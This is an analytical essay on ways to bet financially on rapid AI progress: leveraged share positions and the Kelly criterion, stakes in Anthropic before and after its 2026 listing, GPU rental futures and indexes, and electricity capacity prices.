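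Capital grows more slowly than this average because losses hurt more than equal gains help. An investor who gains 40% and then loses 40% has 84% of the original capital. In general, a gain and a loss of size x multiply capital by 1 − x², which is a cost of about x²/2 per period. A leveraged portfolio has a volatility of Lσ, so its long-run growth rate is about

r + L(μ − r) − L²σ²/2.

The benefit of leverage grows in proportion to L, while the cost grows with its square. Growth is fastest when

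L = (μ − r)/σ².

This is the Kelly leverage. At twice this level, the investor's capital grows no faster than money lent safely at r, and if leverage rises far enough beyond that, the capital shrinks over time.

With an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 40%, which is modest for a portfolio dominated by memory-chip makers, a leverage of four is best only if the shares return an average of 68% a year. The table shows what happens if an investor expects 68% and chooses a leverage of four, but the true average is lower. The growth figures are typical yearly changes in capital.

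| True average return | Kelly leverage | Growth at Kelly leverage | Growth at a leverage of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 4 | +274% | +274% |
| 36% | 2 | +43% | +4% |
| 20% | 1 | +13% | −45% |

If the shares returned an average of 20% a year, someone who held them without borrowing would do very well, but the investor who borrowed in the expectation of 68% would lose nearly half their capital in a typical year.

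Such a mistake is easy to make, because past prices give a poor estimate of μ. If volatility is 40%, an estimate from two years of returns has a standard error of 28 percentage points. An investor whose shares had averaged 68% a year since 2024 could not confidently rule out a true average of 20%.

Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson of the fund's collapse was "You never go full Kelly". At full Kelly leverage, even an investor who knows μ and σ exactly has a one-in-two chance that their capital will fall to half its starting level at some point, ignoring interest. With half the Kelly leverage, that chance drops to one in eight, and the investor still gets three-quarters of the extra growth over safe lending. The formula also assumes that the investor can adjust the position continuously without affecting prices. Situational Awareness was large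 enough that its own sales pushed prices down, so its safe leverage was lower than the formula suggests.

### Other ways to get leverage

Most small investors can't borrow three dollars for each dollar of their own. US rules generally let an ordinary brokerage customer borrow at most half the price of newly bought shares, which limits initial leverage to two times the customer's own money. The broker can later raise its margin requirements and may sell the shares without waiting for the customer to respond.

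Share index futures allow much higher leverage because, like Treasury futures, they require only a small deposit, but the buyer has to cover losses in cash every day. The buyer pays no explicit interest, although the futures price includes a financing cost close to the safe interest rate.

Hedge funds often use total return swaps. A bank usually buys shares and passes their gains and losses on to the fund, which pays interest and posts collateral. The fund's other lenders may not know about the position. Commentators compared Situational Awareness to Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021. Archegos had swaps with several banks, and none of them knew how large its total position was.

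Investors in leveraged exchange-traded funds that hold shares can lose no more than their stake, as with the inverse bond funds, but daily resetting is costly in both. If shares triple over five years with a volatility of 40%, $100,000 in the shares becomes $300,000. With interest at 4% and before fees, it becomes about $330,000 in a fund with a leverage of two, but $164,000 in one with a leverage of three. These results are the same whether the shares rise steadily or fall by half first, provided their daily volatility stays the same.

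Buying call options also caps the loss, but it is expensive. If a share has an implied volatility of 80%, a one-year call on $100,000 of it, with the strike at the current price, costs about $31,000 before allowing for interest. Borrowing $100,000 for a year at 6% would cost $6,000. If the share fell 47% in the first month, as SanDisk did in July, the borrower would be down $47,000 and might have to sell. The call's owner could lose at most $31,000 and would have another 11 months for the price to recover. A fund that held calls in July instead of borrowing could have lost most of what it paid for them, but no bank could have forced it to sell just before the rebound.

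### Leverage or a missing hedge

The Next Web blames the margin calls on the fund's leverage rather than its thesis. The rebound after the sale supports this view. Someone who held the same longs without debt would have lost around a third of their money in July, but could have kept the shares while they recovered. The Free Press also thinks Aschenbrenner was right that AI would advance much sooner than most people expected.

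But he also made a claim about which companies would profit, and the evidence for it is weaker. Progress in AI itself helped trigger July's fall in AI infrastructure shares, because cheaper models made investors less sure that the owners of scarce chips and data centres would keep their high profits. The shares fell sharply again in October.

The fund's short positions made this problem worse. A hedge fund normally shorts shares that are likely to fall along with the ones it owns, so that gains on one side offset losses on the other. Situational Awareness would gain on both sides if AI companies prospered at the expense of software companies, and lose on both if investors lost faith in that idea. Traders call this a Texas hedge. Suppose a fund with $100 of capital owns $200 of shares and is short another $200. If both sets of shares fall by 30%, it breaks even. With the same leverage, it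 loses $120, more than its capital, if the shares it owns fall by 30% and the ones it shorted rise by 30%.

Some banks saw the risk beforehand. Hedgeweek reports that Jefferies had declined to lend because of concerns about the fund's hedging. An executive at a bank that turned the fund down told the Journal that Aschenbrenner's unshakable confidence was a warning sign.

The fund could have survived without a hedge if it had not borrowed, and a real hedge might have let it survive even with the debt. But the most obvious hedge for its long positions, shorting other AI infrastructure shares, would also have cancelled much of its bet on AI. An investor who wants to keep that bet has to limit the loss another way, by holding a smaller position or one that no lender can close.

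## Private stakes in AI labs: Anthropic before and after its listing

Owners of a private stake face no margin calls unless they have borrowed against it. But the stake is hard to sell, and selling it often requires the company's consent. Three sales of shares in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how much early investors could gain and how hard it was to turn the gain into cash.

### FTX's stake

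In October 2021, Anthropic had about 40 employees and had not yet released Claude. Alameda Research, a trading firm tied to the crypto exchange FTX, invested $500 million and received 44.5 million preferred shares, or 13.56% of the company, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026). That price implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with an $8 billion shortfall in its customers' accounts, and its bankruptcy administrators had to raise cash to repay customers.

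Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* reported in February 2024 that FTX's stake had shrunk to around 8% and that Anthropic was worth about $18 billion. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reported that the administrators agreed the following month to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million. An Abu Dhabi fund spent $500 million and Jane Street $100 million. A second sale brought the estate's total to $1.34 billion, or about $30 a share. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, attributes the whole $1.34 billion to Jane Street, but that was the total paid by all the buyers.

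The estate earned 2.7 times what FTX had invested, but it would have earned far more by waiting. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) values the same stake at $43.3 billion at the $97.17 close of Anthropic's first day of trading. At that price, 44.5 million shares would be worth only $4.3 billion, so the figure implies a ten-for-one share split. Amazon's convertible notes, loans that it can exchange for Anthropic shares, also suggest a split, because they convert at about $3.37 a share, close to a tenth of the estate's sale price per share. At the offer price of $83, the stake would have been worth $37 billion.

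EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gets its much higher figure by applying FTX's 2024 stake of 7.84% to a $1.5 trillion valuation. This leaves out dilution, the fall in each owner's percentage when a company issues new shares. By the listing, the same shares made up 2.4% of Anthropic, counting shares the company had promised but not yet issued.

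Between early 2024 and the listing, Anthropic's valuation rose about 84-fold, but its share price rose only about 28-fold because the number of shares roughly tripled. Dilution doesn't necessarily make existing owners poorer, since new investors bring in money. But anyone who multiplies an old percentage by a new valuation will greatly overestimate what a stake is worth.

### An overnight sale in July 2026

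The Situational Awareness fund tried to sell part of its Anthropic stake on July 29, 2026, to help meet its margin calls. Anthropic had to approve any transfer of its shares, so the fund could not hold an open auction and approached only existing shareholders, according to The Next Web. They included the venture capital firms Sequoia and Greenoaks, the investment firm XN and Michael Dell's family office. The fund offered them a 20% discount and 12 hours to decide.

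A group led by Greenoaks worked through the night on the deal, and Anthropic approved the transfer. The group expected to close at eight the next morning and did not know that the fund was also negotiating to sell its listed shares. Once Citadel had agreed to buy most of those shares, the fund no longer needed to sell the stake so cheaply. Aschenbrenner told the group that he had a better deal, which angered some of its members.

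In May, a funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If the number of shares changed little between May and the listing, that was about $57 a share, and a 20% discount would have made it about $46. Less than four months later, investors paid $83 a share. Citadel's discount on the listed shares was only about 10%, even though it bought from the same desperate seller. That seller was a large fund with quick access to rich buyers. A small investor without that access who needed cash that night might not have found a buyer at any price.

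### The listing

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed. The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, the most on record. The banks running the offering then used an option to buy 147 million more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company kept about $117 billion after costs.

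*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. Everyone else had to wait for trading to open the next day, at $111.50. The price closed at $97.17 that day and fell to $88.91 on November 20, or $88.30 by another report. A $100,000 investment at the opening price was worth about $80,000 after two days, while shares bought at $83 were still up 6 or 7%.

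Reports of Anthropic's market value ranged from $1.3 trillion to above $2 trillion because they used different prices and share counts. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes two share counts from the final prospectus. There were 13.4 billion shares after the offering, including those under the banks' option. Employee options, unvested shares, Amazon's remaining notes and other commitments raise the count to 18.3 billion.

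| Shares counted | At $83 | At $97.17 | At $111.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 billion in existence | $1.11 trillion | $1.30 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| 18.3 billion including promised shares | $1.52 trillion | $1.78 trillion | $2.04 trillion |

The larger share count is the better guide for a bettor, because the owners of the promised shares will also have a claim on future profits.

Most early holders could not sell at these prices. A lock-up agreement bars existing owners from selling for a set time after a listing, and Anthropic's ends in stages. Directors and staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the amounts.

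| Date | Additional shares that owners may sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | up to 315 million, besides the 1,127 million in the offering |
| December 15 | up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | up to 303 million |
| January 19 | up to 353 million |
| February 2 | up to 353 million |
| Shortly after the annual results | about 1.7 billion |

More shares will become available for sale over the year. MarketWatch warns that the extra supply could push the price down, but buyers could read the schedule in the prospectus, so the price may already reflect it. For early owners, the bigger danger is a crash before they are allowed to sell. If FTX's estate had kept its shares, it would probably still have been unable to sell any in early December.

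### Ways into a private lab

The most direct way to invest is to buy new shares from the company in a funding round. Anthropic raised $65 billion this way in May 2026. The lab chooses its investors and usually wants millions of dollars from each, so few individuals can take part.

Labs also arrange for employees to sell some of their shares to investors approved by the company. The buyers are again mostly large funds. They often receive common shares, which rank behind the preferred shares of earlier investors if the company fails. People can also acquire a stake by working for a lab. Shortly before the listing, options and stock awards covered about 2.8 billion Anthropic shares, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). But employees whose savings are in their employer's shares can lose both their job and their savings if a rival wins.

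Individuals more often invest through a special-purpose vehicle, a company or fund set up to hold one asset. The investor owns part of the vehicle, and the vehicle owns the shares or, sometimes, part of another vehicle. Each layer adds fees and another manager the investor has to trust. An investor two layers down may have no way to check that the shares exist.

In a forward contract, an employee or early investor takes money now and promises to deliver shares once the company lists. The buyer's counterparty risk grows as the share price rises. A seller who promised shares at $3 and sees them trade at $83 has a strong reason to try to get out of the contract, and may already have spent the money.

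Anyone with a brokerage account can buy listed funds that own private shares. The funds' prices can move far from the value of their assets because investors can't exchange fund shares for the underlying ones. In April 2024, Destiny Tech100, a fund whose holdings included OpenAI, briefly traded at about 20 times its asset value. At that price, $100,000 bought assets worth $5,000. If the assets had tripled and the premium had then disappeared, the investor would have been left with $15,000.

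Tokens that track shares have the opposite problem, since their price may be right but they may give no claim on the company. When the broker Robinhood offered tokens linked to OpenAI to European customers in 2025, OpenAI said that they were not equity and that it had not approved them. Traders can also use perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date in which buyers and sellers make regular payments to keep the price near a reference value. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that, before trading opened, these contracts implied a 25% gain over Anthropic's offer price. The shares opened 34% up and closed 17% up. The contracts avoid transfer restrictions because no shares change hands, but buyers who use leverage can be forced to sell.

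Labs restrict transfers of their shares partly to control who their owners are. OpenAI warned in August 2025 that it would not recognise unapproved sales, including those made through investment vehicles, tokens or forward contracts, and that buyers would get nothing of economic value. Anthropic also treats unapproved transfers as void. If a lab refuses to register a buyer as an owner, the buyer must try to recover the money from the seller. Delaware law, which governs both companies, generally upholds such restrictions against buyers who knew about them.

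Despite the warnings, a vehicle that bought its shares with the lab's approval still owns them, and its investors should receive the proceeds when it sells. The outcome is less clear when those investors resell their interests in the vehicle without approval, because the registered owner of the shares has not changed. Before paying, a buyer should therefore ask to see the lab's written consent to both the vehicle's purchase and the buyer's own.

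### $100,000 through two vehicles

Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into a vehicle that invests in a second vehicle, which owns shares in a lab. Each vehicle charges 5% on entry and 20% of any profit. The lab's valuation then triples, but later funding rounds dilute existing owners by 25%, so a 1% stake becomes 0.75%. The second vehicle then sells its shares at a 20% discount.

| Step | Amount |
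|---|---|
| First vehicle deducts its 5% entry fee | $95,000 |
| Second vehicle deducts its 5% and buys shares | $90,250 |
| The lab's valuation triples | $270,750 |
| New shares dilute the stake by 25% | $203,063 |
| Second vehicle sells at a 20% discount | $162,450 |
| Second vehicle takes 20% of its profit | $148,960 |
| First vehicle takes 20% of its profit | $139,168 |

The investor gains 39% on a lab that tripled in value. Someone who owned the shares directly and sold them at the full price would have $225,000. With the same fees, dilution and discount, the lab's valuation must rise by about 87% for the investor in the vehicle to break even.

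In the fast transition, the costs matter less than access to the shares. If the valuation rises tenfold, the investor ends up with about $382,000, compared with $750,000 for the direct owner. In the crash-first scenario, if the lab's valuation halves with the same dilution, the shares would sell for only about $27,000. The investor can wait for a recovery, but a lab that needs money during a crash has to issue more shares, so existing owners may benefit from only part of the rebound.

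### What a stake in one lab bets on

Even if transformative AI arrives early, it may come from a lab other than Anthropic. Suppose four labs are worth the same today, and early arrival makes the group ten times as valuable but gives all of that value to one of them. Before dilution, an investor who bought equal stakes in all four gets back ten times their money, while one who picked a single lab at random has a one-in-four chance of getting back 40 times their money and otherwise loses everything.

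Competition could also leave every lab with low profits, as investors feared when cheap Chinese models appeared in July. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that its central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The value of a stake in Anthropic therefore depends heavily on whether AI advances as early as the bettor expects. But if AI-led research makes rapid progress at several labs at once, the bettor's forecast could come true without any of them becoming very profitable.

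Anthropic has made large commitments on the assumption that it will keep growing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and commitments to buy $895 billion of computing power, or about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's pace. These commitments work much like debt, because Anthropic owes the payments even if its customers spend less than it expects. Its shareholders therefore have a leveraged bet on AI even if they borrow nothing themselves.

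Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, attributes much of the reported loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of the year to a one-off charge. Mowshowitz traces most of the first-half loss to accounting rules for convertible notes. Amazon, for example, lent $6.2 billion for notes that give it a claim to shares worth $152.8 billion at the offer price. As the share price rises, Anthropic has to record the growing value of such claims as a loss. The reported loss is therefore less alarming than it looks, because it mostly reflects dilution rather than money Anthropic has spent.

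A bettor's return also depends on how much future success is already reflected in the price. PitchBook (2026), a data provider, estimated that Anthropic would need annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, at a gross margin of 40 to 50%, to justify the $965 billion valuation. The offer price was based on a valuation more than 50% higher. In an October post, Cape Fear Advisors estimated returns for investors who bought at a $2 trillion valuation, about what buyers paid when trading opened. If revenue reached $82 billion in the next year and then grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade, they would earn 2.2 to 4.5% a year, less than on a Treasury bond. With revenue of $193 billion in the next year, they would earn 11.4 to 13.9%.

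These estimates rely on the growth rates of earlier technology companies, so someone who expects transformative AI within five years will find them too cautious. But even they can no longer expect a return like FTX's. To earn ten times the offer price, an investor needs Anthropic to be worth about $15 trillion, or $20 trillion if new shares dilute the stake by 25%. That is possible in the fast transition, but a lab worth $18 billion could grow tenfold after a much smaller change. Unlike an option, a share has no expiry date, so its owner can misjudge the arrival of transformative AI by several years and still profit.

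Shareholders may also have to give up some of the gains. OpenAI's original structure capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. Such a cap matters only if the lab succeeds on a huge scale, which is what a bettor on transformative AI hopes for. OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in October 2025. It also gave its nonprofit foundation a right to many more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, so other shareholders would still give up some of an extreme gain.

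Anthropic has no profit cap, but it is a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders can't outvote them. Anthropic has also put 847 million shares, about 6% of those in existence, into a fund for public benefit.

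These duties could cost shareholders money just when a short timeline proves correct, for example if the board delayed a powerful model because it was dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might therefore pay less for the shares. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, but concludes that the company won't slow AI development unless the whole industry does. In the same post, Mowshowitz regards the trust as a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Nobody has yet seen how the board would handle such a decision with more than a trillion dollars of shareholders' money at stake. Profits wouldn't guarantee a payout either, since a government could nationalise the company. OpenAI has also warned its own investors that money may mean little after AGI.

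### The labs still private in December 2026

Of the four labs whose releases Andrews and Farboodi tracked, only OpenAI is still private. Google's AI work belongs to its listed parent, Alphabet, and xAI became part of SpaceX, which listed before Anthropic. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing and plans to go public in 2027, so anyone who buys its shares privately may have to wait a year or more, including any lock-up, to sell them.

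OpenAI has sold some shares to wealthy individuals through banks during its funding rounds. Other outsiders can buy into funds that hold the shares, look for an investment vehicle whose purchase OpenAI has approved, or buy shares in companies that own part of OpenAI, such as Microsoft and SoftBank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the news site Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. Sellers of investment vehicles can therefore charge high fees, and listed funds can trade well above the value of their assets.

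Buying shares in a company that owns part of Anthropic avoids those fees and the transfer restrictions, but gives less exposure to Anthropic. After the listing, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic, worth about $147 billion at the offer price. If a company worth $4 trillion owned a stake of that size and Anthropic tripled in value, the company's value would rise by only about 7%. A $100,000 investment in the company would gain roughly $7,000, or more if its other businesses also benefited from AI.

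## Direct exposure to computing power and electricity

A shareholder in Anthropic needs that lab to stay ahead of its rivals. But every lab needs computing power, and every data centre needs electricity, so a bettor who can't tell which lab will win might buy claims on these inputs instead. The price to watch is the hourly rent for an H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that companies still use widely to train and run AI models.

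### The rent of an H100 since 2023

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has an index going back to 2023 that combines short-term rents with contract prices. It fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.82 in March 2026. Customers who committed for longer paid $2.65 to $3.30 in late 2023, so most of the fall was in the premium for renting at short notice.

Rents then recovered. Armani (2026), in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, estimated from bets on the exchange Kalshi that the H100's rent rose from about $1.70 in March 2026 to $2.75 in August. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes surge pricing in the rental market. H100 rents were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

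The table also includes two figures from the data firm Silicon Data, reported in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), and an October 2026 figure from *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Period | Rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | SemiAnalysis index |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | SemiAnalysis index |
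| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.44 | SemiAnalysis index |
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index |
| March 2026 | $2.82 | SemiAnalysis index |
| March 2026 | about $1.70 | Kalshi bets |
| August 2026 | about $2.75 | Kalshi bets |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |

The measures differ too much to combine into a single series. In March 2026, one was about two-thirds higher than another. But rents clearly fell a long way after 2023, even as AI models improved enormously. Someone who bet in 2023 that better AI would make computing power more expensive would have lost money for at least two years, despite being right that AI would improve.

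### How an index turns rents into one price

According to 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, Silicon Data collects chip rental prices from large cloud companies, data centres and private rental markets, then converts them to a standard hourly price. It has to convert them because the rent for the same chip depends on the provider, region and contract length.

The choice of data matters as much as the conversion. When the transaction index was $2.74 in October, the median advertised rent was $3.53, or 29% higher, though that median came from only 36 listings. Most business takes place under private agreements, so an index may miss the prices that the largest customers pay.

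The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures, worries that providers could manipulate an index. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), a group of lawyers, summarise its concerns in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*. A provider could change its advertised rent, or hold back chips, while the index firm was collecting prices. If the provider also owned futures, it could profit even if nobody paid the advertised rent.

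Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, told a regulatory committee that Silicon Data's indexes were robust because they used data from many smaller cloud companies. Kutler (2026) notes in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* that DRW is an investor in Silicon Data and that Wilson co-founded Silicon Data's sister company, a marketplace that supplies some of the data.

### Futures and swaps on computing power

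The exchange operator CME Group (2026) has designed two futures contracts based on Silicon Data's indexes, one for the H100 and one for its successor, the B200. Each represents a month's rent for one chip. The contracts settle in cash, so nobody has to deliver a chip (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*).

Suppose a bettor buys 50 H100 contracts for a month next year at $2.74 an hour. A month has about 730 hours, so the position covers roughly $100,000 of rent. The bettor gains $100,000 if the index is $5.48 and loses $50,000 if it is $1.37. Daily settlement works as it does for Treasury futures, so a temporary fall in rents can force a sale.

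A swap covers a series of months. An AI developer might agree to pay $2.74 an hour for three years, while a data-centre owner agrees to pay the index price. Each month, whoever owes more pays the difference. This fixes the developer's costs and the owner's income. A bettor could take the developer's side without needing any chips, but would depend on the owner's ability to pay. If rents rise tenfold, an owner who has already rented out the same chips at a fixed price won't have the extra income to cover the swap.

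Unlike gold, an hour of computing power can't be stored. If gold for delivery next year costs much more than gold today, traders can buy gold now, store it and sell a futures contract, which keeps the two prices close together. Without storage, the price of a compute future depends on the rent that traders expect, plus or minus a reward for taking risk. If traders already expect rents to double, the buyer of the future gains nothing when they do.

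### What trades in December 2026

CME planned to start trading its compute futures on October 5, subject to regulatory review, but in August the CFTC asked for public comments instead. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) suggests that computing power may not yet be standardised or liquid enough to support futures. Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the need for a long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product.

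The October date passed without approval, as Campbell had expected (*Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). Later that month, Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By then the regulator had received more than 100 comments (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). On November 18, the exchanges Nodal and Architect were among those still seeking approval (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has also announced compute futures, including one based on an index from the data firm Ornn.

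Kalshi's contracts do trade, but they are yes-or-no bets. In early August, for example, a bettor could pay 30 cents for a contract that would return $1 if the average rent of an H200, another Nvidia chip, exceeded $5 that month. The market was small, according to figures from the research firm Allium cited in *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026). By July 27, Kalshi's chip-rental contracts had a total trading volume of $4.4 million, and its rival Polymarket's had $285,000. Kalshi had about 517,000 contracts open across five types of chip. At 30 cents each, $100,000 would buy 333,000 contracts, equal to almost two-thirds of those open. Two days before contracts closed, the rental prices they implied were typically still about 10% off.

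These contracts also expire too soon for many bettors. The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power* reports that Kalshi's weekly and monthly contracts extend up to a year ahead. Silicon Data publishes estimated prices up to 36 months ahead, but a bettor can trade on them only if someone agrees to write a contract.

Architect has designed perpetual futures for its AX exchange that track the daily rents of GPUs and memory, according to Trading Technologies, a trading-software company. The contracts don't expire, but the regular payments between buyers and sellers can still make them costly to hold.

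Small prediction markets can misprice chip rents. In mid-August, the B200 rented for $6.17 an hour on Ornn's index, and Polymarket prices implied a 65% chance that the rent would end the year below $6. A contract that paid $1 if the rent ended the year at $6 or more would have cost about 35 cents. By November 28, EconoTimes put the B200's implied rent at $9.52, so the contract looked likely to pay off.

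### Owning $100,000 of chips

A bettor who owns chips doesn't need a regulator to approve a contract. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, prices an H100 chip at $25,000 to $40,000. If a chip costs $40,000 including its share of the server and network equipment, $100,000 buys two and a half, which in practice means a share in an eight-chip server that a specialist company runs.

Each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for two and a half chips costs about $2,300 a year. I assume that space, repairs, insurance and the operator's fee take another 25% of the rent. The first-year rent is $2.74 an hour in every column. The last column shows a fast transition in which a large supply of new chips pushes rents down.

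| Over four years | Slow progress | Fast transition, rents rise | Fast transition, rents fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in rent | −30% | +50% | −50% |
| Share of hours rented out | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Rent received | $106,400 | $414,400 | $95,600 |
| Operator and other costs | −$26,600 | −$103,600 | −$23,900 |
| Electricity | −$9,100 | −$9,100 | −$9,100 |
| Resale value | $5,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
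| Total returned | $75,700 | $351,700 | $62,600 |

If progress is slow, the owner loses about $24,000 over four years. Spreading the $95,000 loss in the chips' value evenly gives depreciation of $23,750 a year. The first year looks profitable because the chips earn about $29,200 after costs, but in the second year they earn less than $20,000. To break even over the four years with 70% of hours rented out, the owner needs an average rent of $2.26.

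Unlike a private stake, chips lose value even while they sit idle, and an individual owner may find it hard to keep them rented out. If a crash halved rents in the first year and rents recovered only in the fifth, a shareholder could wait for the recovery, but most of the chips' useful life would be over by then.

### Does early AI make computing power dearer?

Suppose one H100 could do the work of a software developer who costs $50 an hour. An employer would be willing to pay almost $50 an hour to rent it, about 18 times the October rent. If better software let the same chip do the work of five developers, it would be worth up to $250 an hour.

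That cannot last if chips become plentiful, because the AI workers would compete with one another. If 20 million chips each matched one developer and ran around the clock, they would supply as many working hours as 84 million people working 40 hours a week. Pay for such work would collapse long before employers found a use for all those hours, and chip rents would fall with it.

To see which effect wins, let A be the amount of AI work a chip does in an hour, H the number of chip-hours available, and D the strength of demand. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, which means that a 1% fall in the price of AI work raises the amount people buy by about ε%. If a chip rents for P an hour, each unit of work costs P/A, and people buy D × (P/A)^(−ε) units. The chips can supply A × H units. Rents settle where the two are equal:

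P = (D × A^(ε − 1) / H)^(1/ε).

The rent of a chip therefore rises only if D × A^(ε − 1) grows faster than H. Better software raises the rent when ε is above 1, because people respond to cheaper AI by buying so much more of it that demand for chips rises. It lowers the rent when ε is below 1.

If software improves tenfold while D and H stay the same, the rent roughly doubles with an ε of 1.5 but falls by 90% with an ε of 0.5. Even with an ε of 1.5, the rent falls overall if the supply of chips also more than roughly triples. New chips are worse for an H100 owner than better software, because they compete with the H100 without making it more productive, as better software does.

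Data from November 2026 don't show whether the elasticity, ε, is above or below 1. Customers bought 79% more tokens, the units of text that AI models process, while average prices fell by 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If the fall in price caused the whole increase, ε was about 1.2, but if use would have grown by 10% anyway, ε was slightly below 1. Spending had grown by 40% in October, so demand was probably rising for other reasons, and a change in the mix of models could have lowered the average price.

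A longer comparison is more encouraging for chip owners. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it fell roughly 30-fold between June 2025 and October 2026. The H100 rented for $2.36 at the start of that period and $2.74 at the end, though these prices come from different indexes. Demand for AI grew fast enough to keep rental prices up despite better software and many new chips.

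Bettors should check what a contract measures. The regulator mentions in its request that a future could be based on a volume of tokens instead of chip rental. If the tokens had to come from a model of fixed quality, rapid AI progress would make them cheaper even while chips became more expensive. A bettor who bought the token future could then lose almost everything, even if they had predicted the rapid progress correctly.

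High rents also encourage companies to build more chip factories and data centres. Over time, competition should push rents back towards the cost of adding capacity. Anyone betting on computing power is therefore betting that AI's usefulness will grow faster than companies can add capacity, and needs to take profits before supply catches up.

### Electricity

An H100 uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour at the price assumed above, less than 4% of its October rent. If power cost five times as much, its rent would still be more than four times the cost of running it. Data-centre owners would therefore pay very high prices for power before switching off their chips, and other customers have to cut back first when power is scarce.

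A bettor can buy *wholesale power forwards*, which fix a price for electricity at a trading hub in a later month or year. Suppose a bettor agrees to buy 1,667 megawatt-hours next year at $60 each, or about $100,000 of power. If the market price averages $90, the contract gains about $50,000. But power prices often follow natural gas prices, so a mild winter that lowers gas prices could outweigh the effect of new data centres. Most trading is in contracts for the next few years, whose prices already reflect the data centres that traders expect.

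Power plants also earn money for being available when demand peaks. PJM, the largest US grid operator, buys this availability in *capacity auctions*. Prices rose more than elevenfold between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2027–28. The income below is for a plant that can reliably supply one megawatt.

| Year of delivery, starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Income over 365 days |
|---|---|---|
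| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $10,600 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $98,500 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $120,100 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $121,700 |

The last two prices were the highest that PJM's rules allowed. PJM estimated that without the cap, the December 2025 auction for 2027–28 would have reached about $530. The cap therefore cost the owner of one megawatt of capacity about $72,000 for that year, or 37% of what the owner would have earned without it. Even at the capped price, PJM bought about 6.6 gigawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability target. Sellers in this auction need power plants, batteries or customers who agree to use less electricity, so most individuals would have to buy shares in a power company instead.

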